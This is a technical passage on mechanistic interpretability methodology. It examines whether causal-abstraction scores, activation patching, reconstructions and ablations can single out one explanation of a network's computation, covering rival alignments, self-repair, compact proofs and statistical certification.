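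The plateau test needs no labels. The researcher applies the same small random changes to the constructed activation and to real ones, then compares how quickly a late layer's activation changes. Measuring the change in the final probabilities instead can mislead. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence showed a plateau-like curve even when they altered activations just before the model converts them into logits, so no later layer could have produced the curve.

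A researcher who finds a direction to swap by searching should also swap the whole activation at the same place. If swapping the direction has the expected effect but swapping the whole activation doesn't, the direction may rely on a dormant pathway or on two effects that normally cancel. Repeating the search with random weights in the component being tested shows whether the result depends on anything the component learned. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream where possible, because earlier components can't bypass the stream at a given token.

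Finally, the researcher should repeat the intervention in contexts not used to fit it, including some where the answer should not change. In the network that could also answer "C", this means varying the context signal between 0.5 and 1, because the error appears only above 0.75.

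## Whether a successful match singles out one explanation

Suppose an explanation passes a test in which the inserted activations look natural and every output is the predicted one. A different explanation might have passed the same test. To conclude that the network really works as described, a researcher has to rely on four premises:

1. If the network runs the proposed algorithm and stores its variables in the proposed places, interventions there will have the predicted effects.
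2. The interventions had those effects, and the ones nobody ran would have too.
3. The alignment map only translates what the network has stored, and doesn't do any of the computing itself.
4. No incompatible explanation would also have passed.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because causal abstraction defines running an algorithm in terms of such effects. Researchers have found cases where each of the other three is false.

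### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations by counting them. In Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, such as

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A).$$

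The two formulas always have the same output but use different intermediate values. For instance, when A and B are both true, both intermediate values are true in the first formula and false in the second.

The researchers first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that solved the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

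A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count only 0 as "false", and an AND gate if we count both 0 and 1 as "false". Our choice has to fit how we interpret later neurons, which rules out some combinations of interpretations but can leave many.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

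The circuit counts probably include many explanations that would fail a stricter test, because removing everything outside a circuit at once is a lenient test. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, but XOR has only four inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong alignment has few chances to fail. A task with more varied inputs should rule out more competing explanations, though a larger network also has more places to look for them.

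*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when two models agree under all corresponding interventions, their agreement may not identify which part of the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a network and an algorithm.

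### Matching any network to any algorithm

The alignments in the XOR network simply assigned neurons to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They prove that a network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
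- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely produce different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding.

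The proof builds the map layer by layer. The addition example from earlier shows the idea, with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The activation for 17 + 25 identifies the input, so a flexible enough map $\phi$ can translate it into two pieces, a carry and a record of the input:

$$\phi(h_{17+25}) = (1,\ \text{"17 + 25"}).$$

The network doesn't need to have computed a carry, because the map can work it out from the input. Swapping in the carry of 0 from 30 + 47 gives a combination that no real input produces. To insert it, the researcher has to turn it back into an activation:

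$$h^* = \phi^{-1}(0,\ \text{"17 + 25"}).$$

Nothing so far determines what this activation should be. We can therefore define $\phi$ so that $h^*$ makes the network output 32, as the algorithm predicts. For example, $h^*$ could be an unused point near the activation for 15 + 17. Doing the same for every combination gives an IIA of 100%. In deeper networks, the spare neurons preserve a record of earlier values, so we can define the map at the next layer in the same way.

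Once we know where a rotation sends a few vectors, we know where it sends all their sums, so we can't choose a convenient result for each combination separately.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, using rotation-like linear maps and reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs. They first used the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS. IIA fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, so the equality variables seemed harder to find there, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map. The most complex map also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

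One hypothesis, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% even with the nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the identity does seem to be present in the activations.

They then tested sentences like the one about Mary and John on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names recur. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even before the models were trained.

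The researchers tracked IIA for the largest model throughout training. The model started to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model improved and came close to 100% only at the end. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers also became sufficient as training went on.

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a match no longer provides evidence for the algorithm.

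An older version of this worry in philosophy is that any physical system implements any computation if we can translate its states freely enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links the debate about linear maps to the question of which operations on a system can count as evidence that it implements a computation.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A simple map doesn't help if the inputs are too similar. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output.

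In a simple version, the model copies the first input to an intermediate value $m$ and then copies $m$ to the output. Under a proposed explanation, the model still copies $m$ to the output, but $m$ comes from the second input instead of the first.

| Test | Model's output | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), with $m$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
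| Input (1, 1), with $m$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 0), which never occurs | 1 | 0 |

The explanation passes every test that uses natural inputs and intervenes only on $m$. Changing one input alone would expose the error, but it would create an input outside the allowed set. Keeping interventions close to natural data protects against misleading results from unnatural activations, but here it hides the error.

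The Mary and John sentences have the same weakness. The right answer is always both the name that appears only once and the name of the person who isn't giving anything. Ordinary sentences from the templates can't show which of these rules a model uses, though a sentence that repeats both names could.

One commenter suggested that the explanation should explicitly state the condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that this would make the explanation's predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Another commenter argued that some assumption about the inputs is always necessary, because for any finite set of inputs we can invent a model that fits an explanation on all of them but doesn't fit it on another. The author accepted this and replied that researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their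 methods reasonable.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Restricting the maps to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, so a test with this restriction can't confirm that assumption. Other evidence gives the assumption some support. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model. Small recurrent networks, however, do sometimes have such representations.

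*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also find false matches by linking causally unrelated features into a combination that imitates the proposed variable. Rotations failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but a more flexible linear map made spurious pathways more likely. In one such pathway, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

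How much testing on new inputs helps depends on how new they are. In the Pythia experiments, the nonlinear maps worked on sentences that weren't in their training data, so an ordinary held-out set didn't expose them. IIA was low when the test sentences contained only unfamiliar names. This suggests the maps hadn't found a general variable for the order of the names, which should have worked with any names. But the researcher has to decide in advance what should generalise, because a model might have a real variable for common names and process rare ones differently.

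Networks with random weights are a poor control when the maps are very flexible. The random Pythia models already scored about 100%, so the trained models could hardly score higher, and the two smallest scored lower after training. The comparison is more useful with simpler maps, but a higher score for the trained network shows only that it contains something relevant. The network could still be running a different algorithm whose variables correlate with those of the proposed one.

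We could also prefer the simplest map that works. The Pythia results make this appealing, since simple maps succeeded only once the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues could not find a rule for how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map. Researchers debated the same question about probes and proposed several ways to measure the trade-off, but they never settled it.

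Preferring simpler algorithms has a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

Some disagreements may not need resolving. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests checking whether all the best-scoring solutions share the properties we care about, instead of trying to recover one true set of variables. For the XOR network, a researcher could look for what the 159 alignments have in common and make claims only about that.

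### Choosing interventions that separate explanations

More data of the same kind can't separate explanations that agree on all of it. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a version of this point and propose choosing interventions specifically to expose disagreements:

1. List the candidate explanations that fit the observations.
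2. Find an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that was wrong.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a set cost separates the remaining candidates.

An intervention's distance is how far it departs from what was observed, measured, for example, by the number of variables it changes. The remaining candidate explanations may still describe different mechanisms. But if the original list included the true explanation, they all correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention within the distance limit.

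The researchers tried this on networks that read images of three coloured digits. Ink colour was related to the digit's size, so a network could use either colour or shape. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Determining what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

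The guarantee failed when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could then finish normally but certify a false conclusion. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

This method is hard to use on language models mainly because it needs a list of explanations that includes the true one. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whereas for XOR it is possible to write out every formula up to a given size. The number of interventions is a smaller obstacle. With yes-or-no outcomes, separating 1,000 explanations takes at least ten interventions in the worst case, because each can at best halve the list.

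### Testing the metrics on systems with known structure

Systems with known structure can test the metrics, just as artificial activations with known parts can test SAEs. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues used ten simulated systems whose structure they knew, including a gas of colliding particles, predators and prey, a microprocessor simulated down to its transistors, and a transformer compiled from a short program. For each system, they wrote one valid explanation and several invalid ones, then tested more than 30 metrics to see whether each could distinguish the valid explanation from the others.

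Metrics that compare outputs, measure the similarity of representations or use probes did not do so reliably. Metrics based on interventions did better. The researchers' own metric, causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average difference between the explanation and the system after matching interventions:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\,\mu}\left[D\left(\mathcal{H}_{\nu},\ \tau(\mathcal{L}_{\mu})\right)\right].$$

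Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the explanation $\mathcal{H}$, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the system $\mathcal{L}$, $\tau$ translates the system's values into the explanation's, and $D$ measures the difference. In some runs, CAE also randomises the variables that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if they are irrelevant.

The researchers also designed six errors that are hard to detect by observation. The table shows which metrics detected them.

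| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without randomising omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that affects the result | No | No | Yes |
| Omits a backup path to the output | No | No | Yes |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claims that one value affects another when both depend only on the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is wrong only for values that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
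| Overlooks an intermediate value's effect on the output | No | Yes | Yes |

The backup path becomes active only when two omitted variables, $a$ and $b$, differ. The system's output is "$m$ or ($a$ xor $b$)", but according to the explanation it is just $m$. As long as $a$ and $b$ are equal, the explanation looks perfect, even under interventions on $m$. A metric can detect the error only if it changes the omitted variables.

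In the case of the wrong intermediate value, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The proposed explanation is $m = 3x$ and $z = \frac{2}{3}m + 3$, so the two mistakes cancel. For an input of 3, the system has $m = 6$, the explanation has $m = 9$, and both output 9. IIA copies the value an input produces, so the outputs still match. CAE can set $m$ to 6 in both, which gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation.

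We can call this an error only if we know the correct translation between the system and the explanation. If a 6 in the system means 9 in the explanation, the explanation describes the system's computation in different units. The researchers fixed the translation in advance, but for a language model, the translation is usually part of what we're trying to find out.

The study also measured how many interventions a metric needs. Thirty were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, but rare errors took more. In one experiment, a transformer ranked the tokens in a sequence, and the explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. In a sequence of length $\ell$, this happens with probability $1/\ell$, and detecting the error reliably took about $2.5\ell$ interventions. More generally, if an explanation fails on one intervention in 1,000, we need about 3,000 random ones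 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, regardless of the network's size.

CAE's perfect score on the six errors is less impressive because the researchers designed both the errors and the metric. Only two of the ten main systems had any omitted variables to randomise. CAE also evaluates a map someone already chose, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop people from making a map complicated enough to pass.

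### Stating what a conclusion assumes

If a score can't establish a mechanism by itself, researchers need to state their other assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) borrows this norm from economics. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal conclusion over its rivals. The paper lists three for activation patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. For causal abstraction, the alignment found by the search must also be real, not an accident of optimisation.

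They audited ten papers, including the studies of the Mary and John circuit and of price checking in Alpaca:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | None did; six discussed some assumptions and four stated none |
| Does it test whether an assumption is false? | None did; three included a partial check |
| Does it treat a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | Five did, and three did so in part |

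The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both about ways in which such methods fail.

The audit can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. Its judgment of the study of the Mary and John circuit also seems harsh, since that study proposed an explicit criterion for completeness. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no section on assumptions, but they were unlikely to find one because they had read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers treated scores as causal support, depending on how their disagreements were resolved.

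Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. They also want authors to test or challenge each important assumption and explain what would follow if it were false. They concede that this could become a formality, and suggest that reviewers distinguish real tests from standard phrases.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that could reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. In these terms, a patching experiment might show that one circuit can produce a behaviour, but calling it "the circuit for this behaviour" would also require ruling out every alternative of the same kind.

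In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Words such as "encodes" have no agreed meaning in the field, and readers may understand them more strongly than the authors intended, so the study doesn't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Some researchers think that an explanation need only be useful for predicting or controlling the model, even if several mechanisms fit. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail later. How many it has to rule out depends on the purpose. Steering a model may require identifying only the subspace that contains a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within that subspace.

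## What a partial reconstruction leaves out

Rival explanations are a problem even when every test succeeds, and most tests succeed only partly. When a reconstruction scores 95%, the missing 5% may be noise, or it may be the part that produces the behaviour in question. The score therefore doesn't show that the explanation is 95% complete.

### Variance and importance

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates that both average zero. The first has a variance of 99 and the second a variance of 1, for a total of 100. The network's output is the value of the second coordinate.

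| Reconstruction | Mean squared error | Fraction of variance explained | Resulting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the first coordinate | 1 | 0.99 | Always 0 |
| Keeps only the second coordinate | 99 | 0.01 | Correct for every input |

The network loses the behaviour when given the reconstruction with the nearly perfect score but keeps it when given the one with the very poor score. The mismatch between score and behaviour is smaller in real cases, such as the sequence-reversing network, whose outputs were all correct with a reconstruction that had an $R^2$ of 0.83.

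*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example closer to the first row. A small network had learned both an easy feature of its inputs and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two components would have missed a feature that the network computes and uses.

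In larger models, too, a reconstruction that explains less of the variance can preserve behaviour better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of the MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. The corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although they left much more variance unexplained. Adding further terms explained more of the variance but brought the predictions no closer to those of the original model. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

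One response is to train a dictionary to preserve the model's output when its reconstruction replaces the activations, instead of training it to match the activations themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes such "end-to-end" SAEs. They raise the loss less than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents, and they use fewer latents to represent a high-variance direction that barely affects the output. But when the output is the only training target, different random starting points give different dictionaries, and the later layers process the reconstruction differently from the original activation.

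### Errors that an average hides

Averaging over inputs can also hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the original logit difference is 3.5 on each of five sentences. With a constructed activation, it is 5.0 on four of them and −2.5 on the fifth. The mean is (4 × 5.0 − 2.5) / 5 = 3.5, so the recovery score is 1, even though the model now gives the wrong name a higher logit in one sentence out of five. The average absolute error, which is 2.4 logits here, would reveal the mismatch.

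Rare failures barely change the mean loss, even when nothing cancels them. Suppose a reconstruction works perfectly except on one token in 1,000, where it divides the probability of the right token by 20. This adds about 3 to the loss on that token but only 0.003 to the mean. With an original loss of 2.00 and a zero-ablation baseline of 12.00, loss recovered is 99.97%. If the researcher cares about the rare tokens, such as the start of a refusal, this high score doesn't show that the reconstruction works on them.

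Some evidence suggests that simplification concentrates errors in this way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 finding that pruning image networks mainly hurts performance on a subset of examples, which people also tend to find harder to classify.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Friedman and colleagues looked for similar damage across whole datasets. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the correct order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "([", for instance, the model has to close the square bracket before the round one. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

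The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They projected its queries and keys onto a few dimensions, replaced each query and key with the nearest vector from a limited set of typical ones, or made the head attend only to its top-scoring token. They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences.

With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

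The third simplification, attending only to the top-scoring token, led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the right bracket its highest attention, but its attention to other brackets interfered, and the simplification removed that interference.

The fitted versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Knowing only whether a depth is odd or even is enough to tell depth 3 from depth 4, but not depth 3 from depth 5.

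The same gap appeared in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, the model's predictions matched the original model's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar data doesn't always expose a difference.

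Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The data used to fit the simplification may lack the relevant cases, which more varied data could fix. Or the network may represent an important feature weakly, in which case a method that keeps the largest directions will drop it regardless of the data. The later experiment with easy and hard features, which their work inspired, shows that the second problem can occur. These networks are all small, but the helix in GPT-J also worked less well on multiplication than on addition. So in larger models too, a good score on one task is weak evidence about another.

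### Later components that compensate

Tests of necessity can mislead because later components may compensate for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

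When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a model, a later attention layer often contributed more. Later MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backup behaviour comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

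*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which removing a component has a smaller effect than its direct contribution, even though no other component takes over. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a logit and a later one subtracts 70% of that, or 1.4, for a net effect of 0.6. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6, less than a third of the component's direct contribution.

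Other components seem to act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-mover heads from the Mary and John circuit, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Testing components one at a time would not find a completely dormant backup, because removing it from the intact network changes nothing.

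Their method therefore measures how much more a component matters once a chosen set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z - z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the logits, the subscript lists what the researcher has removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. This score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the score isn't just a response to damage in general.

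Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair comes from "counterweights", which oppose a signal all the time and relax when it weakens. They tested four language models on true and false statements. One or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer in each model. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed

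$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. A negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. The straight line matters because a backup that switches on only after a failure would produce a bend or a jump.

On this scale, a standard ablation can do much more than remove a signal. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its opposite, setting it to $v$ gives

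$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

If a neuron's activations are 3 and 1, the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -4/2 = -2$, which moves the signal twice as far past neutral as the opposite statement would. Some of the apparent repair may therefore be a response to a strong false signal.

It is still unclear how many backups are really counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task in detail. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the straight line, all as counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both patterns in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it.

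An incomplete reconstruction can look better than it is because later components can compensate for what is missing. If they make up for 70% of any shortfall, a reconstruction that supplies only half of a 2-logit contribution lowers the output by 0.3 logits instead of 1. Compensation can also make a reconstruction look unnecessary when the network depends on it. Comparing the result with mean ablation, as Makelov and colleagues do, helps because later components can compensate in both cases. A more direct check is to hold those components at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this to the backups they had found, removing the name movers sharply reduced the logit difference.

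### Errors across many layers

When a researcher replaces many layers at once, each receives the errors of the ones before it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound on how these errors grow:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \leq K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, $\delta_\ell$ is the new error from that layer's reconstruction, and $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. Suppose every layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the bound is 0.10 if $K = 1$, but 1.13 if $K = 1.5$. If $K = 0.5$, the bound never exceeds 0.02, because each layer at least halves the error from earlier layers before adding its own.

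In real networks, plateaus around real activations absorb small errors. But when transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the model kept its top prediction on only half of the test prompts. This could happen even if each replacement were good on its own. If each one alone preserved the prediction 96% of the time and the failures were independent, all 18 together would preserve it $0.96^{18} \approx 48\%$ of the time.

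Braun and colleagues distinguish three ways to run such a test. A researcher can replace one MLP at a time, replace them all but give each replacement the original network's activations as input, or replace them all and let the errors carry forward. A reconstruction that exactly copied each MLP's computation would score about the same in all three. A large drop from the second test to the third shows that errors are building up, and a researcher needs both scores to see this.

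Scores can also vary widely between layers. The crosscoder study trained a dictionary on a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, with each latent describing many layers at once. Loss recovered fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The baseline also changes between layers, so the drop doesn't measure accumulated error alone, but a score from an early layer clearly can't represent the other layers.

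### Turning an explanation into a proof

All these problems arise because a score covers only the inputs and replacements that someone tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The proof assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. It therefore has to allow for every possible value, not only the bad values that an adversarial ablation finds by searching.

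Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The proposed explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the four numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, then 50 receives 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) ≈ 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s combined.

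There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can check them all. An explanation is useful if it makes the check much shorter.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
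| Use the full explanation with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

The third proof needs about 67 million times fewer operations than the first, but the accuracy it guarantees is far below the models' true accuracy of 0.9992. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have to be judged together, since the first proof has a perfect bound but requires no understanding of how the models work. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was generally tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

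The last row shows how worst-case assumptions can discard information. Suppose one term is 5 when a variable is 1 and −5 when it is 0, and a second term has the opposite values. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case for each term separately can only show that the sum is at least −10.

Small unexplained errors cause the same problem. The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices in one model, the leftover part could change the difference between two scores by at most about 1.85. Calculating that limit requires multiplying the matrices out, which would make the proof too long. Bounding each matrix separately is shorter but gives a limit of about 43. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the true error is too small to make the head favour a smaller number, but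 the short proof has to allow for an error as large as the effect of raising a number by about 6. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the approach, using proofs to compare explanations of networks trained on a task from abstract algebra. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier ones, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied the idea to MLPs. It aimed to replace checking every input with a method whose computation grows only with the number of parameters plus the number of inputs. For a hypothetical MLP with 512 neurons, a combined 128 input and output dimensions, and 10,000 inputs, this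 would reduce the number of operations from about 655 million to about 76,000.

The crosscoder study shows how to derive such a proof from a learned dictionary without writing it by hand, but the errors are still too large for a meaningful bound on a whole language model. Only the bounds for single MLP layers were informative.

### Statistical guarantees

A weaker guarantee is much cheaper. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each intervention as a random sample and calculates how far the measured average could be from the true one. The researcher first has to state which inputs and interventions the average covers. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard margin of error after $n$ tests is

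$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 2,000 tests and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.03.

This formula holds only if the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result every 100 tests and stops when it looks good will be wrong more often. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a margin that stays valid however often the researcher checks. A simple version widens the margin at 2,000 tests to 0.07. A more sophisticated version accounts for how little the scores vary, and it reduced the margin to about 0.005 in the GPT-2 experiments below.

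The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the average unbiased, the researcher multiplies each score by the intervention's intended probability divided by its actual probability of being chosen. In Asiaee's experiments on a network that reads handwritten digits, updating the choice of interventions after each batch of failures could help find low scores but made high scores slower to confirm.

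Those experiments also show how much the choice of interventions matters. One compressed version of the network agreed with the original 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped but only 56% when the chance was 50%, and both figures can be statistically sound.

For the Mary and John task, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying their activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, it took 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to certify at least 0.95.

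Asiaee limits each sentence's recovery score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, which prevents some of the cancellation described above. In the example with five sentences, a baseline of −3.5 gives four scores of 1 and one of 0.14, so the average is 0.83 instead of 1. But the limit also hides overshoot, because a recovery of 1.4 counts as 1. And a circuit with a certified average of 0.95 can still fail completely on 5% of inputs.

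Asiaee says that the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right. The smallest circuit, for example, consists of only three name-mover heads but recovers 0.964 of the behaviour, almost as much as the circuit with 13 heads. Copying the name movers' outputs from the clean run also copies the results of the earlier heads that determined where the name movers attend. More tests would measure the 0.964 more precisely, but they wouldn't show how the earlier heads produced it.
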